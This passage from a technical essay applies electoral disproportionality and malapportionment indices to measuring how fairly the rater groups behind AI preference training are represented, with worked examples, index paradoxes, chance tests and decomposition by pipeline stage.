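|---|---|---|---|
| A's advantage ratio | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| B's advantage ratio | 1.00 | 1.875 | 2.50 |
| C's advantage ratio | 0.50 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| Loosemore–Hanby | 10 points | 26.25 points | 45 points |
| Gallagher | 10 points | 22.7 points | 39.3 points |
| Rae | 6.7 points | 17.5 points | 30 points |
| Sainte-Laguë | 0.070 | 0.355 | 0.979 |
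| d'Hondt | 1.20 | 1.875 | 2.50 |
| Max–min ratio | 2.4 | 6 | 20 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.047 | 0.188 | 0.540 |

All the indices show disproportion growing from left to right. Election results give a rough sense of scale. Across 23 countries between 1979 and 1989, Gallagher found average values of 8.1 points for the Loosemore–Hanby index, 5.6 points for the least squares index and, converted to the scale used here, 0.073 for Sainte-Laguë. The United Kingdom had the highest averages on all three, at 20 points, 16.6 points and 0.235. Measured by number of raters, the invented pool is not far from an ordinary election on two of the three indices, but measured by comparisons it is more disproportional than the British average on all three.

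None of these indices shows which groups gain or lose influence. Suppose every gap in the example changed sign, so that A had 62.5% of the influence, B 3.75% and C 33.75%. B's advantage ratio would fall from 1.875 to 0.125, and C's would rise from 0.3125 to about 1.69, but the Loosemore–Hanby, Gallagher, Rae and Sainte-Laguë indices would not change. The divergence would rise to 0.408 because B would have so little influence, but that number alone would not identify B.

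A developer who publishes an index should always publish the group ratios with it, because otherwise the developer could replace one dominant group with another and report no change. For the comparisons in the example, a complete report would be "Loosemore–Hanby 26.25 points; A 0.75, B 1.875, C 0.3125".

### Existing measures of rater pools

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied an electoral disproportionality index to preference training. Researchers usually list each group's share next to a target, or report a single gap.

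Sana and colleagues selected a panel of 145 PRISM raters to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education, and gave each panel member equal weight in training. Their quotas allowed each category's share of the panel to differ from its target by at most a tenth of the target, so a group with 50% of the population could make up 45 to 55% of the panel. The largest gap they report between a category's share and its target is 4.4 percentage points.

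These quotas also limit the electoral indices. If every category of an attribute has a quota, all the advantage ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the Loosemore–Hanby index for that attribute is at most 5 percentage points and the Sainte-Laguë index is at most 0.01.

But an index covers only the attributes the developer chooses. The panel came from PRISM's international pool, and only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. If the groups are people inside and outside the country, the Loosemore–Hanby index is 61 points. The Sainte-Laguë index is infinite, because people outside the country have a population share of zero.

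*iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, uses an advantage ratio under another name. It divides each UK postcode area's share of the annotators by its share of the population. The paper cites the average ratio of 1.26 as evidence that most areas are well represented, but the median was 0.95, and 27 of the 124 areas had no annotators.

An average ratio is the wrong summary because weighting it by population would always give 1, and without weights, a few small areas with several annotators each can raise it. The standard deviation of 1.05 is more informative, and the square of its population-weighted version would be the Sainte-Laguë index.

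Other researchers have aimed for proportional results without using an electoral index. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using proportional voting rules to combine raters' judgments. Fazli and Alipour (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Artificial Intelligence*, replace the single reward model with a committee of reward functions and measure its "proportionality error", which is how far the committee's split between pairs of answers departs from the annotators' split.

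### Inequality in how well a model represents each person

The closest published precedent adapts measures of income inequality. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, studied how well a preference model predicts each individual's judgments. They calculated a score E for each person, either the model's accuracy or its error, and measured the inequality of these scores in the way economists measure the inequality of incomes. Three of their measures are:

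- The Gini coefficient, Σ |E_u − E_v| / (2n² × Ē), where the sum covers all pairs of people u and v, n is the number of people and Ē is the average score. It is 0 if everyone has the same score and approaches 1 if one person has nearly all of the total.
- The Atkinson index, 1 − (average of E^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / Ē, where a larger ε gives more weight to the lowest scores. As ε grows without limit, the index approaches 1 − (lowest score / Ē), the version that the researchers reported.
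- The Kuznets ratio, which is the total for the top 20% of people divided by the total for the bottom 20%. A value of 1 means equality.

The researchers needed datasets that record who made each judgment, which ruled out several well-known ones, including Anthropic's and WebGPT's. They used three that do not involve chatbots. Pick-a-Pic contains choices between pairs of AI-generated images. AI-EDI-Space contains 19,990 comparisons of Montreal street views by 22 people, whom its creators selected for diversity. Jester contains ratings of 100 jokes, and the researchers used the ratings of 1,000 people with very different tastes who had rated every joke.

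PickScore is a version of CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, fine-tuned on people's choices in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Among people with more than 20 test comparisons, fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 65.4%. It also reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.11 to 0.08 and the Kuznets ratio from 3.51 to 2.38. But the model still predicted a few people's choices very poorly. The Atkinson index rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95, and accuracy for the best- and worst-predicted people differed by 92 percentage points.

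Some of this inequality is probably due to chance. If PickScore were equally accurate for everyone, measuring its accuracy on 20 comparisons per person would still produce a standard deviation of about 11 points across people, compared with the 18.5 that the researchers observed. When they included people with fewer comparisons, the Atkinson index reached its maximum of 1, which happens if the model is wrong on every comparison for even one person.

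The street-view model showed much less inequality, with Gini coefficients of about 0.01, but it was right only about half the time. It tended to be more accurate for people who gave cautious scores near zero. In the joke experiment, average error fell during training while the Gini coefficient and the largest error rose. Everyone had rated the same jokes, so unequal amounts of data could not explain the difference.

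The researchers also tried rescaling people's scores before training. In Jester, the Gini coefficient of the errors was 0.14 with simpler scaling and 0.10 with a method designed to preserve unanimous preferences. But the second method also had a higher average error, about 0.89 compared with 0.27, and almost triple the gap between the largest and smallest errors. These figures are not strictly comparable, because rescaling changes the units of the errors. Still, a Gini coefficient can fall without anyone being better served, since it measures inequality relative to the average.

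### Fit and influence

Gowaikar and colleagues measure how well a model fits each person, not how much that person influenced it. In Pick-a-Pic, they found only a weak relationship between how much training data a person supplied and how accurately the model predicted that person's choices. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports a similar result for models designed to predict each annotator's judgments. These models were more accurate for annotators who agreed more with others, but not significantly more accurate for those who supplied more annotations, so much of the annotators' success was what Barry calls luck.

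*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measures fit for groups instead of individuals by comparing the survey answers that reward models score highly with the answers that demographic groups gave. Different reward models ranked the groups in a fairly consistent order, but this does not show whether the best-matched groups influenced training.

In the two-answer example, influence is distributed much less equally than fit. The Gini coefficient for fit is 0.055 if each member of the population is assigned their group's success rate at β = 1 (43.75% for A and C, 56.25% for B). It rises to 0.306 for influence, where each person is assigned their group's advantage ratio instead.

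Economic measures can therefore also describe influence if they use the advantage ratios. Borooah's *The Proportionality of Electoral Systems* (2002) proposed an Atkinson-type index of differences in parties' seats-to-votes ratios. For rater groups, an Atkinson index weighted by population share with ε = 1 equals 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios, or 0.171 in the example. This is a rescaling of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.188), since 1 − e^(−0.188) = 0.171. Setting ε to 2 gives more weight to C's low ratio and raises the index to 0.318.

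### Individuals and groups

Inequality among individual raters is different from disproportion among groups. If all 100 raters in the example made 16 comparisons each, the Gini coefficient of their activity would be 0. The Loosemore–Hanby index would still be 10 points, because the pool would have too many raters from A and too few from C. If the groups instead supplied 50, 30 and 20% of the comparisons, but one person in each group made nearly all of its comparisons, the Loosemore–Hanby index would be 0 and the Gini coefficient would be close to 1.

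A disproportionality index can rate a pool as proportional even when one person supplies most of a group's judgments. Members of a group often disagree, so that person's judgments may represent the rest of the group badly. Developers should therefore report how unevenly judgments are spread among the raters in each group, as well as the index for the groups.

Researchers can calculate inequality among individual raters without knowing their backgrounds. For WebGPT, the five busiest of 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. If those five did equal amounts of work and the other 51 shared the rest equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.41, and any inequality within either group would raise it. For Community Alignment, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that the median rater made 67 comparisons. This is close to the average of about 65, which suggests that a few very active people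 did not dominate the dataset.

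## Choosing an index: paradoxes, axioms and chance

Political scientists have found faults in all of these indices. Some arise because seats can't be divided, and most of those disappear when a developer can give comparisons fractional weights. Others depend on how an analyst divides people into groups, and these are more serious for raters than for elections because a rater pool doesn't come with a list of groups the way an election comes with a list of parties. All the calculations for raters below are adapted from work on elections.

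In elections, the choice of index often makes little difference. Across 82 elections, Gallagher found correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 between the Loosemore–Hanby, least squares and Sainte-Laguë indices, though the d'Hondt index correlated with them at only about 0.5. Israel ranked fourth most proportional of 26 cases on Rae's index but between ninth and thirteenth on the first three, because Rae's index divides the total gap between vote and seat shares by the number of parties, and Israel had 13 to 15. The indices may agree less often for rater pools, which can have large groups with no raters or raters from outside the target population. Elections rarely have such problems.

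### Indices and allocation methods

Each allocation method minimises a different index, so Gallagher objects that the choice of index can determine the result of a comparison between methods. Loosemore and Hanby compared electoral systems using their own index and found that largest remainders was the least disproportional. They were bound to get this result, because largest remainders always produces the lowest possible value of their index.

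This objection does not apply if every group has raters and the developer can weight comparisons freely, because every index is lowest when each group's influence share equals its population share. It becomes relevant when exact proportionality is impossible, for example when group C has no raters, so A and B must have all the influence.

| Index | Best shares for A and B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
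| Loosemore–Hanby | Any split with at least 50% for A and 30% for B | 20 points |
| Gallagher | 60% and 40% | 17.3 points |
| Sainte-Laguë | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.25 |
| d'Hondt | 62.5% and 37.5% | 1.25 |
| Kullback–Leibler | None | Always infinite |

Minimising the Sainte-Laguë or d'Hondt index keeps A and B in their original proportion of 5 to 3. Minimising Gallagher's index gives each group 10 extra points, which favours B, the smaller group. If a developer chooses weights to minimise one of these indices, reporting a low value of that index shows only that the calculation worked.

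The Loosemore–Hanby index also inherits the paradoxes of largest remainders. In Gallagher's example of the "new state" paradox, two parties compete for two seats. A has 68 votes and B has 22. The index is lower if A takes both seats (24.4 points) than if each party takes one (25.6). Then a third party wins 10 votes from people who had not voted before. The votes for A and B are unchanged, but the index is now higher if A takes both seats (32 points) than if A and B take one each (28). The Sainte-Laguë index is lower with two seats for A in both cases.

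Kestelman's *Apportionment and Proportionality* describes a related paradox from the United States. After the 1880 census, enlarging the House of Representatives from 299 to 300 seats would have reduced Alabama's allocation from eight to seven under the largest remainders method. The same can happen in a small panel of raters. If three groups make up 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of the population, they get four, four and two places on a panel of 10, but five, five and one on a panel of 11.

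Fractional weights remove both paradoxes as long as every group has raters. If a group has none, Gallagher's index still has a mild version of the first paradox. Suppose the population contains only groups A and B, in the proportion 5 to 3. The index is then lowest when A has 62.5% of the influence and B has 37.5%. If the developer adds group C to the target population but finds no raters from it, the index is lowest at 60% and 40%, even though A and B are still in the proportion 5 to 3. The Sainte-Laguë index does not have this problem.

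### How the analyst draws the groups

Gallagher compares a two-party election with an eight-party one that is equivalent to the first with each party split into four equal parts. The split halves his index, as he intended, but leaves the Loosemore–Hanby and Sainte-Laguë indices unchanged.

Treating many small gaps as less serious than a few large ones makes some sense for parties, which are separate organisations competing for votes, but the analyst chooses how finely to divide demographic groups. Suppose an auditor divides A, B and C into ten age bands each, and every band has the same advantage ratio as the group it came from. Gallagher's index falls from 22.7 points to 7.2, not far above the average for the elections Gallagher studied, although nobody's influence has changed. The Loosemore–Hanby, Sainte-Laguë and Kullback–Leibler values stay the same.

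Kestelman found the same effect in the 2004 European Parliament election in Britain. Treating all parties that won no seats as one party raised Gallagher's index from 8.3 points to 10.7 and left the Loosemore–Hanby index at 14.7. Kestelman asks why overall disproportionality should change when total under-representation has not.

Trinity College Dublin's instructions for calculating the indices address this for elections by recommending a common level of detail. They advise listing every party with more than 0.1% of the vote separately, and certainly every party with more than 0.5%. No comparable rule exists for raters, whom an analyst can divide by decade or year of birth, and then again by religion or region.

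Merging groups can lower the other indices. If the auditor combines B and C, the merged group has 50% of the population and 62.5% of the influence. B's excess offsets C's deficit, so the Loosemore–Hanby index falls from 26.25 points to 12.5, and the Sainte-Laguë index from 0.355 to 0.0625. Splitting groups never lowers these two indices or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so their values for broad groups are lower bounds for any finer division of those groups. Gallagher's index can fall when groups are merged or when they are split.

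The safest protection is to publish the list of groups before recruiting raters. An auditor who chooses the groups afterwards should report results for several ways of dividing the raters into groups.

### Small groups and outsiders

The Loosemore–Hanby and Gallagher indices barely rise when a small minority is underrepresented. If a group with 1% of the population has no influence and every other group's share of influence rises in proportion, the Loosemore–Hanby index is only 1 point.

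The Sainte-Laguë index uses relative gaps, which solves this problem only for over-representation. A group with 1% of the population adds 0.01 to the index if it has no influence, and 0.16 if it has 5% of the influence. A developer who recruits extra raters from a small minority can therefore get a much worse score than one who excludes the minority. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has the opposite bias, since it becomes infinite if any group in the target population has no influence. In that case the smallest advantage ratio would be 0, which is a simpler warning and also identifies the group.

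The Sainte-Laguë index is infinite whether one rater in a thousand comes from outside the target population or more than half do, so infinite values are less useful when they come from outsiders. A better report would give the outsiders' share of influence separately, then calculate the index for everyone else after rescaling their shares to add up to 100%.

The d'Hondt index can depend entirely on one tiny group. In Italy's 1983 election, the Val d'Aosta Union won 0.159% of the seats with 0.076% of the votes, a ratio of about 2.1. This made the election the most disproportional of Gallagher's 82 by the d'Hondt index, although Italian elections were in the most proportional third by every other index. Gallagher suggested counting only parties with at least 5% of the vote, but any such cutoff is arbitrary. Austria's Freedom Party won 4.98% in 1983, and if it had won 5%, Austria would have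 moved down to eleventh place in the ranking. In a pool of 100 raters, a single rater from a group with 0.5% of the population gives that group a ratio of 2.

For larger groups the d'Hondt index has a useful interpretation. Its reciprocal is the largest fraction of the population that the existing influence shares could represent in exact proportion. In the example this is 1/1.875, or 53.3%. It consists of all of group B (30% of the population), 20 percentage points from A and 3.3 from C. The other 46.7% would have no influence.

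### Dalton's principle of transfers

Dalton's principle comes from the study of income inequality. Under it, any measure of inequality should fall when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one, as long as the poorer person doesn't become the richer of the two. For elections, the principle applies to moving seats from better-represented parties to worse-represented ones.

The Loosemore–Hanby index fails this test when both parties are over-represented or both are under-represented. Kestelman imagines moving two seats from the Conservatives to Labour in the 2004 election, where both parties had too many seats and the Conservatives had the larger excess. The transfer lowers Gallagher's index from 8.3 points to 7.7 but leaves the Loosemore–Hanby index at 14.7. Kestelman defends this result because the transfer doesn't change the parties' total excess.

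The defence is much weaker for raters. In the three-group example, A and C are both under-represented. If a developer gave all of C's influence to A, the Loosemore–Hanby index would still be 26.25 points, but the Sainte-Laguë index would rise from 0.355 to 0.438.

Taagepera and Grofman point out an ambiguity in the principle itself. One party may have more excess seats while another has a larger excess relative to its size, so it is unclear which of them is "richer". The same ambiguity applies to deficits. A and C fall short by similar amounts, 12.5 and 13.75 points, but A has 75% of its proportional influence and C has 31%. Moving 5 points from A to C has a different effect on each of three indices:

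| Index | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore–Hanby | 26.25 points | 26.25 points |
| Gallagher | 22.7 points | 23.2 points |
| Sainte-Laguë | 0.355 | 0.329 |

Gallagher's index rises because A's gap grows to 17.5 points, and squaring gives that gap a lot of weight. For a small transfer, the Sainte-Laguë index and the Kullback–Leibler divergence both fall whenever the giving group has a higher advantage ratio than the receiving group. An advantage ratio measures influence per member of the population, just as average income measures money per person, so these two indices fit Dalton's original idea best.

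Goldenberg and Fisher also connected the Sainte-Laguë index to Dalton's principle. They used a more restrictive definition of a transfer to prove that the index falls when a seat moves from an over-represented party to an under-represented one, as *New Indexes for Measuring Electoral Disproportionality* (Arredondo, Martínez-Panero and colleagues, 2020) reports.

Some such restriction is necessary because seats can't be divided. In Denmark's 1998 election, the Social Democrats were over-represented by less than 0.1 percentage points and the Liberals were under-represented by even less. One of the 175 seats was equal to 0.57 percentage points, so moving a seat from the Social Democrats to the Liberals would have created larger gaps than it closed. Arredondo and colleagues use this election to show that both the Loosemore–Hanby and Gallagher indices can rise after a transfer that appears to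 help. The same problem applies to small panels of raters, but not to fractional weights, because a developer can transfer as little weight as necessary.

### Scorecards and axioms

Taagepera and Grofman tested their 19 indices against 12 criteria, such as whether an index uses every party's share and whether it runs from 0 to 1. They slightly preferred Gallagher's index, but called its advantages over Loosemore–Hanby debatable. The d'Hondt index came last, meeting 3.5 criteria.

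Counting how many criteria an index meets treats them as equally important, and their order of importance is different for raters. Protection against arbitrary categories matters more than the convenience of a range from 0 to 1. A fixed range can also mislead, because Gallagher's index cannot reach its maximum if the population has more than one group. If outsiders supplied all the comparisons in the example, the Loosemore–Hanby index would be 100 points but Gallagher's only 83. *An Upper Bound on the District-Level Disproportionality* (2025) makes a similar point about elections, where the highest value possible in a free and fair contest is below 1.

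Koppel and Diskin (2009), in *Measuring disproportionality, volatility and malapportionment*, replaced the criteria with a formal list of properties, including a precise version of Dalton's principle. They showed that the cosine measure satisfies all of them. It treats the two sets of shares as arrows and uses the cosine of the angle between them:

Σ pq / √(Σ p² × Σ q²)

The cosine is 1 if all the shares match. It is 0.88 in the example, an angle of 28 degrees. Some researchers divide the angle by 90 degrees to get an index from 0 to 100%, which here gives 31%.

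Unlike Gallagher's index, the cosine stays the same if an auditor splits every group into the same number of equal parts. It can still change if the auditor splits only some groups. For example, dividing A and C into ten equal parts each and leaving B whole would reduce the angle from 28 degrees to 18.

Koppel and Diskin's properties do not single out one formula. They also modified Gallagher's index so that it satisfies the whole list, and this version always ranks cases in the same order as the cosine. Squaring the cosine would not break any of the properties either. Stronger assumptions are necessary to arrive at a single index. Any index with the following four properties must be the Loosemore–Hanby index or a fixed multiple of it:

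- Only the shares matter, not the total number of seats.
- When a result moves in a straight line towards perfect proportionality, the index falls at a constant rate.
- Moving a seat between two over-represented parties, or between two under-represented ones, changes nothing if both remain so.
- Moving one seat away from a perfectly proportional result has the same effect whatever the sizes of the parties.

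Changing the third property leads to a different index. Suppose the index must stay the same when seats move between parties, as long as another party keeps the largest gap. Then the only possible index is the size of that largest gap, up to a fixed multiple. With three groups, as in the example, the largest gap equals the Loosemore–Hanby index.

A developer can therefore judge the index by its properties, but three of the four are doubtful when applied to raters. Because of the third property, C could lose all its influence without changing the result. Under the fourth, the index would rise as much if a group entitled to one of 300 raters had none as if a group entitled to 100 had 99. The first treats four men among six raters like 400 men among 600, although the imbalance in the smaller pool could easily be due to chance. Arredondo and colleagues conclude that no perfect index exists, because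 none of the existing ones has every desirable property.

### Influence values that are not shares

The indices fail when a measure of influence can be negative. For example, dividing the groups' Shapley values in the two-answer example by their total of 0.0625 gives shares of about −553% for A, 967% for B and −313% for C. The Loosemore–Hanby index is then 937 points, although its maximum should be 100. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is undefined because it requires the logarithm of a negative number.

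Adding a constant to every value or replacing negative values with zero would avoid the error messages, but the index would then depend on the adjustment. Developers should report signed effects for each group and use the disproportionality indices only for measures that produce true shares, such as input shares and sensitivities.

### How much disproportion chance would produce

Even a perfectly fair random draw rarely produces a perfectly proportional pool. The Sainte-Laguë index has a practical advantage here, because multiplying it by the number of raters, n, gives Pearson's chi-square statistic:

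n × Σ (q − p)² / p = Σ (actual raters − expected raters)² / expected raters

Here q is each group's share of the raters. If the developer draws raters at random from the target population, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. For three groups and 100 raters, the index therefore averages about 2/100, or 0.02.

The pool in the example has an index of 0.07 by raters, so the statistic is 7.0 on two degrees of freedom. A random draw would produce a value at least this large about 3% of the time. With the same shares, the result depends heavily on the size of the pool:

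| Raters | Statistic | Chance of a value at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 500 | 35 | About 1 in 40 million |

For shares of comparisons, the effective number of raters is a better choice for n than the number of comparisons. It is the square of the total number of comparisons divided by the sum of each rater's squared number of comparisons. In the example this is 1,600² / 34,000, or about 75, and multiplying it by the index of 0.355 gives a statistic of 26.8. If raters were drawn at random and their activity were unrelated to their group, a value this large would occur less than twice in a million draws. Using all 1,600 comparisons as n would wrongly give 569, because it would treat every comparison as coming from a newly drawn person.

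Chance affects the other indices too, and its effect grows with the number of groups. With 100 randomly drawn raters, the Loosemore–Hanby index averages about 5.4 points for three groups of 50, 30 and 20%, but about 12 points for ten groups of equal size. Kestelman suggests calling an electoral system fully proportional if the index is below 10 points and semi-proportional if it is between 10 and 15. By that standard, a fair draw of 100 raters from ten equal groups would usually count as only semi-proportional. A threshold for raters would therefore have to depend on the number of groups and the size of the pool.

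The test's approximation is poor if a group's expected number of raters is below about five. An auditor who tests 20 unrelated attributes should expect about one result below 5% by chance. Few developers draw raters at random, so a low probability usually confirms only that recruitment or willingness to take part differed between groups. A high probability doesn't make an imbalance harmless, because the model learns only from the raters who took part.

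### Unavoidable disproportion

A small panel can be disproportional even if the developer selects it as well as possible. Seven people cannot match population shares of 50, 30 and 20%, which would require 3.5, 2.1 and 1.4 members. The best whole-number split under both the largest-remainders and Sainte-Laguë methods is four, two and one, which gives a Loosemore–Hanby index of 7.1 points.

Gallagher suggested that it might be fairer to compare a result with the most proportional one attainable than with perfect proportionality. Arredondo and colleagues turned this into an index. They calculate how many seats each party would get if a chosen method allocated all the seats nationally, with no threshold or bonus for the winner. They then count how many seats would have to move between parties to turn the real result into that allocation, and divide by the total number of seats.

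In Denmark's 1998 election, the Loosemore–Hanby index was 1.75 points, or about three seats. The largest-remainders and Sainte-Laguë methods would both have produced the actual result, so by their standard none of the disproportion was avoidable. In Germany's 2013 election, the index was 15.7 points. Two parties narrowly missed the 5% threshold, and parties without seats won almost 16% of the vote in total. The Sainte-Laguë method would have allocated 96 of the 631 seats (15.2%) differently, so almost all of the disproportion was avoidable.

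For a panel of seven raters with five members from A, two from B and none from C, the Loosemore–Hanby index is 21.4 points. Moving one place from A to C would produce the best possible panel of seven and lower the index by 14.3 points. The remaining 7.1 points are unavoidable because places must be whole numbers. In a larger panel of 145 members, like the one Sana and colleagues used, this rounding would add only about 0.3 points for the same three groups.

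Whether disproportion is avoidable depends on what the analyst takes as fixed. Gallagher notes that even British elections produce the most proportional result possible within each constituency, because each has only one seat. By that standard, none of their disproportion is avoidable. Arredondo and colleagues instead compare British results with a national allocation and find that about 20% of the seats were avoidably misallocated in an average election from 1983 to 2017.

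The same applies to raters. If C has no raters and the pool is fixed, at least 20 points of disproportion are unavoidable, since no weighting can give C any influence. A developer who can still recruit could avoid all 20 by adding raters from C. In the original example C has ten raters, so weighting alone could remove all 26.25 points. An auditor should therefore state whether "avoidable" means avoidable by weighting the existing data or by recruiting more raters.

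### Which index to use

No index works for every purpose.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the overall imbalance | Loosemore–Hanby | Can miss transfers between under-represented groups |
| Comparing sets of weights, or testing for chance | Sainte-Laguë | Small for excluded minorities, infinite with outsiders |
| Finding groups with little or no influence | Smallest advantage ratio | Unreliable for very small groups |
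| Finding a dominant group | d'Hondt | Unreliable for very small groups |
| Comparing a pool with published election results | Gallagher | Depends on how finely the analyst divides people |
| Judging a small panel | Avoidable disproportion | Depends on the allocation method and on what is fixed |

For most audits, the Loosemore–Hanby index is the best headline figure because readers can understand it as the percentage of influence that would have to move between groups to make their shares proportional. The Sainte-Laguë index is better for choosing between alternatives, since it responds to every transfer of influence and comes with a test of whether chance could explain the result. The Gallagher index's popularity in political science is a weak reason to use it for raters, because there is no standard for how finely to divide them into groups.

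## Tracing disproportion to pipeline stages and overlapping groups

The three-group example has a Loosemore–Hanby index of 26.25 points, but it doesn't show whether the developer should recruit different people or divide the work differently. Election scholars face a similar problem when they measure malapportionment, the mismatch between districts' shares of the population and their shares of the seats. Malapportionment can arise when a country allocates seats to its states, or later, when each state draws its districts. One measure of it splits exactly into a part for each stage, and a developer can apply the same method to a rater pool.

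### Measures of malapportionment

Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, measured malapportionment in 78 countries using MAL, the Loosemore–Hanby index with districts in place of parties. They found high malapportionment in Africa and especially in Latin America. Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Distorted Democracies*, report average MAL values of 6 points for lower houses and 26 points for upper houses. The example's pool scores 10 points when measured by raters, somewhat worse than an average lower house, and 26.25 points when measured by comparisons, about the same as an average upper house.

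Lawyers and journalists often prefer the max–min ratio, which divides the highest number of people per seat in any district by the lowest. Japan's Supreme Court relied on this ratio when it criticised the country's electoral map, although the ratio ignores every district except the two extremes.

*Malapportionment in Space and Time* (Kamahara, Wada and Kasuya, 2021) shows that both measures can miss real differences. In its example, four states share six seats in three different ways.

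| State's population | Seats, case 1 | Seats, case 2 | Seats, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 80,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **MAL** | 63.3 points | 63.3 points | 63.3 points |
| **Max–min ratio** | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Divergence** | 1.110 | 1.022 | 0.989 |

Case 1 gives 4,000 people three times as many seats as 15,000 people, and case 3 does the reverse. MAL stays the same because both states are over-represented in all three cases. The divergence in the last row falls as the seats move to the larger state.

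This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with p as a district's share of the voters and q as its share of the seats. In real elections it correlates strongly with MAL, so the choice between them makes little difference to a country's overall score. Its main advantage is that it splits into stages.

### Splitting the divergence among nested units

Suppose a country first allocates seats to states and then divides each state into districts. The divergence for the whole country is

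Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) + Σⱼ pⱼ × (divergence among the districts within state j)

The first term compares each state's share of the voters with its share of the seats. The second is the average inequality within states, weighted by their shares of the voters. Some countries also reserve seats for minorities, overseas territories or citizens abroad. Kamahara and colleagues first separate the districts for these seats from the rest of the country, which adds a third term.

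The measures cover 440 elections in 112 countries between 1925 and 2017, although 44 of the countries have only one election in the database. Latin America was the most malapportioned region. Special seats added to malapportionment in New Zealand and Slovenia, but hardly at all in Croatia and France.

The split also shows why malapportionment in the US House of Representatives fell sharply in the 1960s. The improvement came from redrawing unequal districts within states, which already had roughly fair numbers of seats. Kamahara and colleagues therefore call it a "redistricting revolution" instead of the usual "reapportionment revolution". In Japan, between 1963 and 1967, a new allocation of seats among prefectures reduced malapportionment, while inequality among the districts within prefectures grew slightly.

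The nested formula applies directly to raters when small groups lie inside larger ones. Suppose group A lives in one country, and groups B and C live in another. Each country has half of the target population, but the first provides 37.5% of the comparisons and the second provides 62.5%. The total divergence of 0.188 splits into 0.032 between the countries and 0.156 within the second country, so an auditor who reported only national totals would miss 83% of the divergence.

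### Splitting it among pipeline stages

Recruitment and activity are not nested in this way, because one follows the other. If r is a group's share of the raters, the divergence splits as follows:

Σ p ln(p/q) = Σ p ln(p/r) + Σ p ln(r/q)

The first term compares the population with the raters, and the second measures how far unequal activity moves the data toward or away from the population. This use of the formula is an adaptation. In the example, recruitment contributes 0.047 and unequal activity contributes 0.140, about three-quarters of the 0.188 total. The two figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

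For any index, subtracting the value before a stage from the value after it gives that stage's contribution. The Loosemore–Hanby index rises from 10 points to 26.25, so activity adds 16.25. But this index would not change if a stage only moved influence between under-represented groups, whereas the divergence would. The divergence also shows how each stage affected each group.

| Group | Recruitment | Activity | Total |
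|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.091 | +0.235 | +0.144 |
| B | 0 | −0.189 | −0.189 |
| C | +0.139 | +0.094 | +0.233 |
| All groups | +0.047 | +0.140 | +0.188 |

A positive entry means the stage reduced the group's share. Activity is the main problem for the whole pool, but recruitment causes about 60% of C's shortfall. If the developer gave every rater the same amount of work, C would still have only 10% of the influence, half its proportional share.

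A developer can add later stages in the same way. Counting only the comparisons on contested topics adds 0.352, more than recruitment and activity together. Quality checks that removed five of C's ten raters would add 0.107 to the total for all comparisons, more than twice as much as recruitment. The Loosemore–Hanby index would rise only from 26.25 to 28.1 points, because C's share was already small.

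### When a stage's contribution is negative

For a single election, each of Kamahara and colleagues' terms is a divergence or an average of divergences, so none can be negative. A pipeline stage's contribution, by contrast, can be negative because a later stage can offset an earlier imbalance.

Suppose the pool still has 60 raters from A, 30 from B and 10 from C, but each rater from A makes 10 comparisons, each from B makes 12 and each from C makes 24. The groups then supply 600, 360 and 240 comparisons, or 50, 30 and 20% of the data, which matches their shares of the population. Recruitment contributes +0.047 and activity −0.047. The activity term can be negative because it weights the groups by their shares of the population, not of the raters.

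Correcting only one stage can therefore make the final shares less proportional. If the developer in this example recruited a proportional pool but left the workloads unchanged, the groups would supply 37.3, 26.9 and 35.8% of the comparisons, and the Loosemore–Hanby index would rise from 0 to 15.8 points. Before changing any stage, a developer should recalculate the final shares for the whole pipeline.

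The example also shows that the split depends on the order in which the auditor adds the stages. An auditor who started from a proportional pool, added the unequal workloads and then added the real recruitment would attribute +0.063 to activity and −0.063 to recruitment. Adding the stages in the order they happen is a reasonable convention, but it does not prove that the first stage caused the disproportion. In the original example the order makes no difference, because the average workload is 16 comparisons whether the pool is proportional or not.

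Kamahara and colleagues do get negative terms when they compare two elections. They split the change in malapportionment into the effects of population movements and political decisions, and either effect is negative when it reduces malapportionment. In *The Malapportionment-Generating Process in Latin America*, Kamahara applies this method to Argentina, where population changes steadily reduced malapportionment. In India, which left its electoral boundaries unchanged from 1977 to 2004, malapportionment grew as the population shifted.

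Preference data can become outdated in the same way. If the three groups' shares of the model's users changed from 50, 30 and 20% to 40, 30 and 30%, the divergence of the example's data would rise from 0.188 to 0.308, even if the raters and their comparisons stayed the same.

The stage that contributes most to the index may not be the one that most affects the model. Beramendi and colleagues compared voters' economic views with those of their legislators in 65 democracies. Malapportionment accounted for more than half of the total distortion in only about one in ten lower-house cases, because electoral rules and other institutions also contributed. Similarly, training settings and the consistency of rater groups can outweigh any imbalance in the data.

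### Balanced attributes and unbalanced combinations

So far we have treated each person as belonging to one group. But each person has an age, a gender, an education and a place of residence. A pool can match the population on each of these separately while missing many of the combinations.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a classifier for a population split evenly by race and gender. The classifier accepts Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it appears fair on either attribute alone, even though it accepts every Black man and no Black women.

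The same pattern can occur in a rater pool:

| Combination | Share of population | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, urban | 25% | 50% |
| Younger, rural | 25% | 0% |
| Older, urban | 25% | 0% |
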